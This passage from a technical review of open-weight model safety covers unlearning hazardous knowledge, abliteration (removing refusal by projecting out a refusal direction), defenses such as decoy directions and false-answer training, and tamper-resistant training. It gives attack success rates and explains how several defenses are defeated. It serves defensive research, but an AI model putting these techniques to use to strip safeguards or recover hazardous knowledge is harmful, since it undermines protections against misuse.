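Most of the improvement came from CIR, which lowered accuracy after the attack by 18.6 points in cybersecurity and 29.1 in biology, while MCU alone lowered it by 3.8 and 1.3. Adding MCU to CIR lowered it by another 5.6 and 3.3 points, but SAM helped more than MCU in cybersecurity. With both CIR and MCU, MMLU accuracy stayed within a point of the original 65.1%.

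The small differences are uncertain because the final scores came from about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions, a fifth of the full sets of 203 and 144. MCU's result in biology also depended on how many directions it removed. Accuracy after the attack was 36.7% with two directions, worse than CIR alone, and 24.2% with 32. The combination was also less robust in another model, Qwen3-8B, which reached 36.4% accuracy in cybersecurity after the attack.

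Some of the apparent recovery may be guessing. In Sondej and Yang's sample of 28 cybersecurity questions, the attack raised CIR's accuracy on 21. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of those 21 questions, but in only one of the other seven. Neither team attacked a model that had never learned the material. In Deeb and Roger's experiment with invented birth years, such a model scored up to 31.2% after retraining, so accuracies of 26–32% could mean that removal was nearly complete.

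### RepSelect's results

Sondej and colleagues measured the average probability that a model assigns to each token of the correct answer. On WMDP biology, the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 16.0%. RepSelect lowered this to 2.0%, and fine-tuning on other hazardous facts raised it to 3.8%, recovering 13% of the drop. Quantization and fine-tuning on general biology text had almost no effect.

Qwen3.5-9B kept more. Its score went from 6.7% to 2.3% after unlearning and back to 3.4% after fine-tuning, about half the original value.

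Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect's reduction after the attack was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best other method. The ratios are so high partly because every method had to stop at the same small amount of disruption to ordinary text, and the other methods had unlearned very little by that point. NPO, for example, had lowered the Llama score only from 16.0% to 13.7%. Making the limit 30 times as large didn't close the gap. The other methods still scored above 11% after the attack, while RepSelect scored 0.5%, though its MMLU accuracy fell from about 71% to 49%.

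When the Llama model generated its own answers, their overlap with the reference answers was 28.3% without unlearning and 16.9% with RepSelect after the attack. The best rival method had 25.2%. The lower probabilities therefore corresponded to worse answers.

The RepSelect model's score on WMDP biology with five solved questions in the prompt is harder to interpret. It was 0.1%, compared with 51.7% for the original model. Sondej and colleagues label the measure as accuracy in their table but elsewhere describe it as the probability of the answer text. If it is accuracy, 0.1% is far below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so the model must be either avoiding the correct option or no longer choosing an option.

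### What RepSelect's proposition proves

Sondej and colleagues also offer a proof that fine-tuning mostly misses their edit. Let G be the gradient that RepSelect calculates for one matrix on the forget set. SVD writes it as

G = σ1 u1 v1^T + σ2 u2 v2^T + ...

with the singular values σ in descending order. Let P project onto the top k input directions, v1 to vk, and let P' = I - P project onto the rest. The proposition makes two assumptions:

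- The unlearning change avoids the top k directions, so ΔW_unlearn P = 0. RepSelect satisfies this only approximately, because it shrinks those directions without deleting them.
- The attacker's total change has the same singular structure as the forget-set gradient, so ΔW_attack = c G for some number c.

It follows that

|ΔW_attack P'|^2 / |ΔW_attack|^2 = (sum of σ_i^2 for i > k) / (sum of all σ_i^2)

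where the bars denote the size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In words, only this share of the attack lands in the directions that unlearning changed. If the singular values are 10, 3 and 1 and k = 1, the share is (9 + 1) / (100 + 9 + 1), or 9%.

The algebra is correct, but 9% is a share of the *attack*, not of the unlearning edit. The attacker follows the same gradient that unlearning moved against. In an idealized case, unlearning subtracts G P' from the matrix and the attacker then adds G. The total change is

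-G P' + G = G P

so the attack has restored the weaker part completely. In the example, unlearning removed the terms with singular values 3 and 1, and the attack put both back, although they made up only 9% of its squared size. Under the proposition's own assumption, a large enough attack can therefore undo the whole edit. It would also make a large change along the strongest direction, and the resulting damage to the model may be what limits the attacker in practice.

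An attacker with different facts is less likely to reverse the edit. Their gradient should resemble G along the shared directions but not along the weaker ones, which depend on individual facts. The proof also covers this case if the top k input directions match, with the attacker's singular values in the formula. However, the protection then comes mainly from the attacker not having the right facts. The assumption is most plausible for a single training step, since the gradient changes once fine-tuning has corrected the strongest directions.

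The proposition also doesn't guarantee safety because a behavior can return while the edit stays in place, as refusal partly did in the models that Glass and colleagues fine-tuned. Suppose a matrix has a single row, (1, 1), and its output is the score for an abusive reply. The input (1, 1) gives a score of 2. Unlearning changes the row to (1, 0), which lowers the score to 1. An attacker can then raise the score back to 2 by changing only the row's first entry, which makes the row (2, 0) and leaves the edit in place.

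This route suits tendencies better than facts, because the new row also raises the score for every other input with the same first coordinate. That can make a model abusive in general, but it can't match particular answers to particular questions. Sondej and Yang had already warned that CIR's assumption is weaker for tendencies, because the representations behind a harmful tendency may appear in many texts.

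RepSelect's results on abuse fit this concern. The researchers tried to remove a tendency to give advice on harming animals, and measured the probability of harmful replies:

| Model | Original | After RepSelect | After fine-tuning on harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.156 | 0.128 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.128 | 0.090 | 0.183 |

Both models ended up above the unattacked originals. Sondej and colleagues instead compare them with original models that received the same fine-tuning, and report a reduction of about 13%. They point out that this reduction compounds, since 0.87^50 leaves about 0.1% of the original probability for 50 tokens. But at 0.156 per token, any exact 50-token reply already has a probability below 10^-40. A model can phrase a harmful reply in countless ways, so making one wording rarer doesn't show that the model is less likely to produce a harmful reply.

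### Attacks that know about the defense

Xiao and colleagues tested an adaptive attack against their own method. The attacker has the original model and fine-tunes the unlearned one until its MLP activations match the original's on some of the forgotten facts. With CIR and MCU combined, accuracy on the other forgotten facts rose only from 25.8% to 28.7% in cybersecurity and from 23.9% to 28.0% in biology. A model unlearned with gradient ascent returned to its original accuracy.

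They describe this attack as strictly stronger than ordinary retraining, but in cybersecurity it recovered less (28.7% compared with 31.6%). One possible reason is that it minimizes the total squared difference in activations, which gives strong directions the most weight, while MCU puts its changes in the weak ones. An attacker who knew this could rescale the differences so that weak directions counted as much as strong ones, but the team didn't try this. Like other attacks that need the original model, this one is unrealistic.

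Sondej and colleagues tried two attacks that target the weak directions. One applied RepSelect's shrinking step to the fine-tuning updates. The other deleted the 512 strongest directions and trained only in the remainder. Neither recovered as much as ordinary fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, the second attack raised the probability of correct biology answers from 2.0% to 2.7%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 3.8%.

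These results suggest that knowing where the edit is doesn't help an attacker who doesn't know the missing facts. But the teams that built the defenses ran all of these tests, and an outside attacker would have more reason to look for a weak point.

### A projection that stays in the model

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, add a projection to the model instead of changing its weights. After chosen layers, their method (MRP) multiplies the hidden state by

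P = I - Q^T Q

where the rows of Q are the directions to remove. To choose these directions, they first delete from the unwanted activations everything that lies within the span of 200 harmless ones. The strongest remaining directions become the starting point for Q. They then train only Q, to make the model worse on the unwanted material without losing accuracy elsewhere. By default, each new subject adds just two directions at each of two layers.

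The team designed MRP to handle successive removal requests. Gradient ascent had lowered Llama-2 7B's accuracy on biology questions from 64.0% to 36.3%, but accuracy recovered to 44.7% after the team unlearned chemistry and then physics. MRP uses projections, and later projections can't restore a direction that an earlier one removed. After MRP had unlearned four subjects, the model's accuracy on the unlearned material was 30%, close to random guessing.

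The relearning test fine-tuned the model on two categories of biology questions after removing its knowledge of a third, related category. After five epochs, accuracy on the removed category was 38.3%, compared with about 50% for most other methods and 35% for guessing.

Wu and colleagues call the projection irreversible, which is true of a single vector because P maps many different vectors to the same result. But the original weights never change, so anyone who can edit the downloaded model could restore the original exactly by setting every P to the identity matrix, without data or training. Wu and colleagues don't say whether their attacker could train Q or remove P.

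A developer could instead merge such a projection into the last matrix of an MLP, leaving no separate part to delete. But the result would be an ordinary weight projection, and further training could change the matrix so that it writes along the removed directions again. MRP is better suited to a fine-tuning service, where the provider can keep the projection fixed and active, as in Nadaf's experiments.

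The directions that MRP removes may not contain the knowledge itself. MRP chooses them partly by how much removing them hurts the model's answers. PB&J also uses this criterion, and tampering recovered most of the knowledge that PB&J had seemed to remove.

### Never learning the material

O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, whereas the methods above all try to remove something from a trained model. A first filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. In one version, a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the data. The stricter version left out every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.

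The attack on the filtered models was far heavier than the ones on CIR or RepSelect. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, while the attack on RepSelect made ten passes over 282 short sentences. These two attacks also tested different things, because the filtered models could learn the missing subject from the larger corpus, whereas the 282 sentences were chosen to exclude the tested answers.

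The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning better than models protected with circuit breakers, with or without additional adversarial training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid the circuit breakers.

O'Brien and colleagues controlled for guessing more carefully than most. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP biology, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models scored at chance on this version before any attack. Perturbing the activations raised scores on the multiple-choice version but not on this one, so the models may have become better at guessing without gaining any knowledge.

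Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The larger drawback is that a developer has to choose what to exclude before training begins. Applying the method to an existing model means training it again from scratch, in this case on 550 billion tokens, whereas the attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filters also deliberately erred toward removing too much, so some harmless biology was lost.

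Filtered models can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt, and adding circuit breakers doesn't prevent this once an attacker fine-tunes the model. This ability could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology.

The team also trained models on deliberately false text about biological threats, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn. This didn't improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false text still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

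These results concern knowledge, and filtering may protect less well against toxicity. Teaching a model a missing subject takes a lot of technical material, but a few examples may be enough to teach it an abusive style. Ten toxic examples were enough to undo part of REPO's effect on GPT-2 Medium. That model had seen toxic text in its original training, so the result only suggests how a filtered model might behave.

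### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to copy an unlearned model's behavior into either a new model with random weights or a damaged copy of the unlearned model. The model being trained learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so if unlearning has hidden a fact well enough that it no longer affects those outputs, the fact should not be passed on.

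Unlearning usually suppresses a model's outputs but leaves the knowledge in its weights. That is enough here, because the developer can throw those weights away and keep the new model. The suppression must be thorough, since any trace of the knowledge in the output probabilities could still reach the new model.

Sondej and colleagues say that distillation into a fresh model is effective but takes about as much compute as the original training. Unlike filtering, it doesn't require the developer to identify the hazardous material before that training begins. According to O'Brien and colleagues, though, the distillation study was smaller than their own, with models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps, compared with 6.9 billion parameters and 10,000 steps.

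## Removing refusal by projection, and defenses against it

In abliteration, an attacker uses projection to remove a model's refusal behavior, which defenders want to preserve. Developers of open-weight models can try to make the edit fail or make the edited model less useful. Anyone who later deploys a weakened model can try to strengthen its refusal again.

### The evidence for a refusal direction

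Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models and found in each one a direction whose removal suppresses refusal and whose addition causes it. The models had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. Some developers used preference optimization for safety training and others used ordinary fine-tuning, so the finding doesn't depend on one training method.

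On the Qwen models, projecting the direction out of the weights worked about as well as attacks tailored to each request. Its attack success rate on HarmBench was 84.3% for Qwen 14B, compared with 83.5% for GCG, which optimizes separate text for every request. The larger Llama-2 models, like the 7B version, resisted the attack much better with their default system prompts. The prompt lowered the success rate from 61.0% to 6.9% at 13 billion parameters and from 62.9% to 4.4% at 70 billion.

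### One direction, several or a cone

Researchers disagree about whether one direction is the whole story. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, reviews the dispute. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by gradient descent and found cones of them. A cone contains every combination

a1 v1 + a2 v2 + ...

of a few basic directions in which no weight a is negative. They also found that two directions at right angles can still affect each other when someone intervenes on one of them. Piras and colleagues reported that removing several directions works better than removing one.

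Other results support a simpler account of refusal. Joad and colleagues found that steering with distinct refusal directions had nearly the same effect. Another study found one dominant direction in Llama-3-8B, with smaller ones at right angles to it that adjusted refusal in particular settings such as role-play.

These findings can all be true, because a behavior may have many triggers and still depend on a component they share. Suppose v1 = (1, 0) and v2 = (0, 1) both cause refusal, as does every direction in the cone between them. Their average has direction d = (0.71, 0.71). Projecting d out of v1 leaves (0.5, -0.5), which is outside the cone because its second coordinate is negative. Removing one direction could therefore disable refusal throughout the cone, although it might not if later layers also respond to what remains.

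Young's experiments give weak evidence about how many directions refusal has. One method tested removes four directions, and another removes one and then restores the original lengths of the matrix rows. The one-direction method left less refusal in six of the eight larger models. The methods differ in other ways too, so this doesn't settle the question, but removing more directions isn't always better.

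### Whether newer models resist better

Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) is a newer form of abliteration whose developer reported that projecting out a direction works poorly on the latest models. ARA adjusts each chosen matrix so that its outputs on harmful requests resemble those on harmless ones, while its outputs on harmless requests stay the same. This doesn't require estimating a direction.

In November 2026, Young tested the claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release. Every method had the same search budget and the same limit on how far the first token of a harmless reply could shift. The WildGuard classifier then labeled replies to 972 harmful prompts not used in the search. The table shows the newer release's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. The direction-based column averages three methods, or four for the small Qwen pair.

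| Older and newer release | Before any edit | After direction-based removal | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | -26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | -2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | -1.2 | -0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Resistance rose unevenly. The OLMo pair best fits the ARA developer's account, since the two unedited models refused about equally often and only the direction-based methods did much worse on the newer one. In the large Qwen pair, however, ARA had the larger drop in performance. Part of the increase in both Qwen pairs is also because the newer models refused more before editing.

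Averaging across methods hides large differences between them. The one-direction method that restores row lengths left 3.6% of the harmful prompts refused on OLMo-2-32B and 65.0% on Olmo-3.1-32B. With the method that removes four directions, the refusal rate differed less between the two models, rising from 27.3% to 41.7%. On Gemma-4-31B, plain difference-of-means removal did not reduce refusals. The edited model refused 90.1% of the prompts, and the original refused 89.3%.

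The source of the prompts could reverse a result. Young had compiled 200 of the 972 prompts from collections of requests for malicious code, and the rest came from four public test sets. For the Gemma pair, direction-based removal left 49.3 points more refusal in the newer model on the code prompts but 6.8 points less on the public ones. The weighted average is

(200 × 49.3 - 772 × 6.8) / 972 = 4.7

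so an auditor who used only public prompts would have concluded that the newer Gemma was slightly easier to abliterate. In the OLMo pair the newer model kept more refusal on both sets, but the increase was 45.2 points on the public prompts and 4.8 on the code prompts.

The measured refusal rate also depends on the judge. Across 42 edited models, counting stock refusal phrases in the first 100 tokens gave nearly the same average as WildGuard, but for a single model the two differed by 7 points on average. Over whole replies, the phrase count found 8.4 points more refusal, mainly because long, compliant answers often contain a late disclaimer. The two methods agreed well on the original models (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less well on the larger edited ones (0.40). No human labeled the replies, so it isn't clear which method was more accurate.

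The results also vary with the random seed used in the search. When Young repeated the search on the small Qwen pair with a different seed, refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The repeat did not reproduce the 14.2-point increase after ARA. Young ran each search on the larger models only once. When Young allowed for this kind of variation, the only difference between releases that stood out under both statistical models was the OLMo increase after direction-based removal.

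The figures also don't show how much refusal would remain after a stronger attack. A publicly available abliterated version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, while Young's best version refused 14.0%. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the rates were 0.7% and 10.8%. In both cases, average scores on capability tests changed by no more than a point.

### Resistance that comes from the architecture

Some of the resistance may have nothing to do with safety training. The Gemma and OLMo models in the study normalize the output of each attention block and MLP before adding it to the residual stream, and they multiply every coordinate by its own learned gain. A projected matrix writes nothing along d, but the gains can tilt its output back toward d. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the edited output was (0.16, -0.12), whose coefficient along d = (0.6, 0.8) was zero. With gains of 2 and 1 it becomes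 (0.32, -0.12), whose coefficient is

0.6 × 0.32 - 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096

These models may therefore still write along d after full projection unless the edit accounts for the gains.

Young corrected one method for this, and refusal fell further in all four models, by between 3.1 and 19.9 points. But the correction also lowered Gemma-4-31B's scores on five capability tests by an average of 21.4 points. It explains little of the OLMo result, since the gap between the two OLMo releases for that method narrowed only from 61.4 to 57.0 points.

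### Training while the direction is ablated

One way to protect refusal is to remove the refusal direction during safety training. ReFAT (2024) fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while the direction is missing from its activations. The model can't rely on the direction in that state, so it has to learn another way to refuse. Young reports that ReFAT cut the success rate of directional ablation on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. DeepRefusal ablates the direction at random during fine-tuning, so that the model learns to rebuild refusal after losing it, and cut attack success by about 95%.

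The main drawback of ReFAT is that it makes models refuse too many harmless prompts. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, tested a public ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B on harmless prompts that look harmful. It answered 60.4% of them, compared with 94.8% for the original model. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell from 7.89 to 7.37 out of 10. Training each of the other models they tried took about eight hours on one high-end GPU. The protection varied, and directional ablation still succeeded 57.6% of the time on Mistral-7B.

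Young cites a study of one 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved the refusal representation to an earlier layer but left it low-dimensional. An attacker could presumably still remove it by estimating the direction at that layer.

Extended-refusal fine-tuning trains a model on longer refusals, which spread the refusal signal over many token positions. Ordinarily, the activations just before the reply carry most of that signal. According to Young, abliteration lowered the refusal rates of models trained this way by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% for ordinary models. Like ReFAT, this defense requires new fine-tuning for every model a developer releases.

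### Why moving the direction fails

A defense that takes less work is to move refusal to a different direction without changing the model's behavior. This stops an attacker who uses an old estimate of the refusal direction, but not one who makes a new estimate from the protected model.

Suppose a defender rotates the whole residual stream by a matrix Q and adjusts the other weights to match. Every activation h becomes Qh. If the original difference of means was v, the attacker now measures

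mean of Qh on harmful requests - mean of Qh on harmless requests = Qv

which is the refusal direction in its new position. With d' = Qd, ablating it gives

(I - d' d'^T) Qh = Q(I - d d^T) h

because Q^T Q = I. The attacked model is just a rotated copy of the model the attacker would have had without the defense. Other linear changes fail for a similar reason, since averages pass through any linear map.

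Muhamed and colleagues saw this on Llama-3-8B. Ablation with a newly estimated direction succeeded 85.1% of the time on the unprotected model, 68% after they rotated the refusal direction, and 86% after they rerouted the representation of refusal. Rerouting therefore gave no protection. Rotation helped a little, perhaps because an edit to a real network only approximates the ideal case above.

Refusal aliases, Truong's defense, are a more elaborate disguise. If r is a refusal direction and a is a random vector, the one-direction version replaces a writing matrix W with

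W' = W + (a - r) r^T W

W' writes along the alias a whatever W would have written along r. Truong then adjusts the reading matrices so that they respond to a as they used to respond to r. The model behaves almost as before, but its refusal signal now lies along a.

After the defense, Truong estimated the direction again and projected it out. The results are refusal scores, not rates, and a higher score means a stronger tendency to refuse:

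| Model | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.03 | 5.69 |
| Llama-3-8B with aliases | 10.24 | 7.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.12 | -16.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B with aliases | 7.20 | -1.31 |

The aliases reduced the drop from 4.3 to 2.4 on Llama and from 23.1 to 8.5 on Gemma, though Gemma's final score was still negative. The protection may have been only partial because an alias is also a linear replacement, so a new difference of means can pick it up. With the aliases, Llama's accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.8% on MMLU and from 70.2% to 68.8% on GSM8K. Gemma's accuracy on math problems fell much more, which makes the defense hard to recommend for that model.

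Truong also reports a HarmBench attack success rate, but it is 2% even for the two unprotected models. The rate was evidently measured before projection, so it doesn't measure how often the models would comply afterwards.

### Decoy directions

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) leaves refusal where it is and adds a second signal that distorts the attacker's estimate. Muhamed and colleagues take over a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the model. Each of these neurons reads the refusal coefficient a and writes along a decoy direction u, at right angles to the refusal direction r. The amount it writes is

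s β a^2 σ(β a)

where s and β are positive constants and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. For a clearly negative a this is nearly zero. For a large positive a it grows with the square of a, so harmful requests produce a much larger decoy than harmless ones do.

Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ by 1 along r and by 10 along u. The difference of means is (1, 10), and dividing by its length, about 10.05, gives the attacker's direction (0.0995, 0.995). This direction is nearly all decoy. Muhamed and colleagues prove a general limit on its overlap with refusal, which in this simple case is

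overlap ≤ refusal difference / (decoy difference - refusal difference) = 1 / (10 - 1) = 0.11

The true overlap here is 0.0995.

A small overlap isn't enough to preserve refusal, however. If an activation contains both signals, (1, 10), it lies along the attacker's direction, and ablation removes all of it, including the refusal part. The order of the layers seems to prevent this. If the decoy comes first, ablation removes it before later layers write their refusal signal, (1, 0). Because the attacker's direction is almost all decoy, ablation leaves 0.99 of that signal. This fits the team's finding that decoys have to sit at or before the layers responsible for refusal, and that placing them earlier matters most when only a few layers carry refusal.

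On Llama-3-8B, DDO lowered the success of ordinary directional ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%. Random decoys lowered it only to 72.3%, so most of the reduction comes from optimizing the decoys. With DDO, the success rate was also below 10% on models from five other families. One optimization run takes about two minutes on a single GPU and leaves the rest of the weights unchanged. On Llama, MMLU fell from 68.1% to 66.8% and MT-Bench from 7.89 to 7.38. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered fell from 94.8% to 91.6%.

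Stronger attacks did much better. The team tried Heretic, an automated tool that searches over many weight edits, and also an adaptive attack that estimates a direction, ablates it and then estimates another, up to eight times. These are the attack success rates on Llama-3-8B:

| Defense | Ordinary ablation | Best edit found by Heretic | Repeated estimation, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | – |
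| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% |

RepBend is another trained defense that reshapes a model's representations of harmful content. DDO's result in the last column comes from a version with more varied decoys than the one in the other columns.

A low attack success rate under ordinary ablation is evidently a poor guide to resistance against other attacks. ReFAT trains models against ablation, but it gave almost no protection against Heretic. Repeated estimation had a success rate of at least 58% against every defense in the table, though it also damaged the models. By the eighth round, the MT-Bench score had fallen to 5.82 for DDO and 4.01 for ReFAT.

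If a defender spreads a fixed total decoy strength B evenly over k directions, each decoy gets only B / sqrt(k), so each of four decoys is half as strong as a single one would be. A defender therefore has to guess how many directions an attacker will remove. With a single decoy signal, attack success rose from 4% when the attacker removed one direction to 39% when the attacker removed 16.

DDO also isn't meant to stop people who fine-tune the model or have a copy from before the edit, and it doesn't help much against persuasive prompts. PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, succeeded 37.5% of the time against DDO and 55.1% of the time against the unprotected model. Most of the trained defenses did at least as well as DDO against PAIR.

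### False answers once refusal is gone

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal. The defense trains a model to behave normally before abliteration and to give fluent but wrong answers to hazardous requests afterward.

Training switches between the two states of the model. In simplified form, the first stage minimizes

loss = error on false answers (refusal direction ablated) + error on refusals (intact model) + λ × change on harmless text (intact model)

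where λ sets how strongly training protects ordinary behavior. Each false answer resembles a real one but gets one critical element wrong. A second stage samples answers from the attacked model and trains it to prefer the flawed ones to the usable ones.

Russinovich showed that a behavior can depend on the attack in this way by training Qwen3-14B to write a harmless marker phrase in response to certain prompts. After training under simulated abliteration, the model wrote the phrase in 0.55% of its replies before the attack and 99.98% after it. After ordinary training, it wrote the phrase in 78.31% of its replies before the attack and 0.14% after it.

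Russinovich applied the full method to eight models from five families, and seven met the targets set in advance. After abliteration, between 51% and 90% of these seven models' answers to new hazardous requests contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, according to a language-model judge. That was 27 to 84 points more than in attacked models without the defense. Qwen3.5-9B missed the targets, at 20%. Only part of gpt-oss-20b's 73% is due to the defense, because the attacked model already made fatal errors in 45% of its answers without it.

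The false answers also persisted under several other attacks on Qwen3-14B. Five variants of refusal removal left fatal flaws in 91–96% of the answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance left fatal flaws in 53–65%, since a confident wrong answer can still be judged compliant.

Repeated sampling is a more serious weakness. If correct details recur across many answers while the errors vary, an attacker can combine the most common details. With 64 samples per prompt, this method produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of prompts on Qwen3-14B, 25% on gemma-4-31B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. Each rate comes from only 24 prompts. On Qwen3-14B, an attacker who could check every detail independently would have obtained a correct procedure for 41.7% of prompts.

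The downsides for ordinary users vary by model. Qwen3-14B still refused every harmful test request and did as well as before on GSM8K. On the largest model, with 122 billion parameters, a measure of how much the model withholds on harmless requests rose by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was below the limit of 0.10, but the confidence interval extended above it, to 0.111.

The false answers can also be dangerous, because a procedure that fails as written may still be unsafe to attempt. Russinovich says that deployment would need stronger checks on their content. Like refusal aliases and DDO, the defense also depends on keeping the original model private.

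### Strengthening refusal again

The same algebra can add refusal. Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), from Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, replaces each writing matrix W with

W' = W + α d w^T

where w^T is the average of W's rows and α sets the strength. For an input z, the edit adds α w^T z along the refusal direction d. Since w^T z is the average coordinate of the matrix's normal output, nothing in the formula makes the push depend on whether the request is harmful. With W as the identity matrix, w = (0.5, 0.5). The input (1, 1) then gets a push of α toward refusal, and (-1, -1) gets an equal push away from it.

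The edit still raised refusal in practice. Yi-6B-Chat refused 81.3% of harmful requests before the edit and 99.5% after, while the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99.6% to 97.7%. That share fell further in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 98.6% to 91.4%.

ROSI also worked on the Dolphin models, whose developers had fine-tuned them to ignore safety rules. Those models refuse too rarely to give a clear refusal direction, so the researchers estimated it using a system prompt that told the model to reject harmful requests, then removed the prompt for testing. Dolphin3.0-Llama3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 65.8% to 100%, and its MMLU score hardly changed. But that test covered only direct requests, and protection remained very weak on others. Attack success fell only from 54.7% to 47.2% on HarmBench and from 90.3% to 82.3% on a set of role-play jailbreaks.

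Two methods from November 2026 target models that lost some of their refusal during ordinary fine-tuning. The first is SPECTRA, from *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. It changes the output h of a matrix to

h' = h + α (d^T P h) d

Here d is the refusal direction of the model before fine-tuning, and P projects onto the directions in which the matrix's output is strongest on harmful requests. The push is therefore large when the matrix's output resembles its outputs on harmful requests and small otherwise. In a simpler version of the edit on a medical Llama-2 model, GCG's success rate fell from 31% to 4% with the original model's direction, but only to 25% with a direction estimated from the fine-tuned model.

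The full method helped some models far more than others. On a Gemma-2 model fine-tuned for finance, GCG's success rate fell from 66% to 1%, and the rate of harmful answers to finance questions fell from 71.8% to 7.0%. On a Llama-2 finance model, GCG's success rate fell only from 62% to 47%. SPECTRA raised false refusals of harmless requests by an average of 0.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ROSI in the same test. The Gemma finance model lost some general ability, with its accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test, falling from 91% to 86%.

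Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, estimate one direction from a safety-trained model and use it to patch every model that others have fine-tuned from it. The patch

W' = W + λ d d^T W

is the amplifying form of weight projection, and users can attach or remove it like a LoRA. Across eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B, safety scores averaged 4.9 points below the safety-trained original. The patch raised them by about 8.5 points, so they ended up above it. The average over safety, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests and general ability recovered by only 2.3 of the 4.2 points lost.

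The four Qwen3-1.7B derivatives had instead lost 20.1 points on answering harmless requests, while their safety scores had not fallen on average. Strengthening refusal is a poor remedy for that loss, and on Qwen the choice of direction involved sharper trade-offs between safety and usefulness. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the patch protects against anyone who can edit the weights or adapt jailbreaks to it.

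The two newer methods can't repair a full projection along the same direction. If abliteration has made d^T W zero, λ d d^T W is also zero, and the patch has no effect. SPECTRA's term is zero too, because P then contains only directions at right angles to d. ROSI can still add a nonzero term, since the average row w^T doesn't have to be zero.

None of the three prevents a second abliteration. They all add a term of the form d q^T to the matrix, where q^T is some row vector, and projecting d out again gives

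(I - d d^T)(W + d q^T) = (I - d d^T) W

Abliterating the strengthened matrix gives exactly the same result as abliterating the matrix without the added safety, however strong the addition was. Such additions can therefore help someone who deploys a weakened model and controls its weights, but they give no protection once an attacker can download the strengthened model and find the same direction.

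## Tamper-resistant training and how it is tested

In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attacks on the model's weights and adjusts the weights so that real attacks achieve less. Attackers try to remove the model's refusal behavior or restore hazardous knowledge, so a successful attack is a safety failure.

### TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning, and then repeats four steps:

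1. It fine-tunes a copy of the current weights θ on harmful data for 64 steps.
2. It measures how unsafe the attacked copy has become.
3. It changes the original weights in the direction that would make the attacked copy safer.
4. In the same update, it trains on harmless text, to keep the model's predictions and residual stream there close to what they were.

In symbols, TAR minimizes

λ_TR × (average of L_TR(attack(θ)) over simulated attacks) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

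where the two λ values set the balance between safety and general ability. To protect refusal, L_TR is the DPO loss, which is low if the attacked copy still prefers refusals to harmful replies. To protect against the return of hazardous knowledge, L_TR is low if the attacked copy is unsure of the next token in hazardous text. Simply penalizing correct predictions worked less well. The model learned to disrupt the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered.

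An exact gradient for the third step would have to account for how a change in θ alters every step of the attack. TAR approximates this gradient by treating the attack as a fixed shift added to θ. It calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

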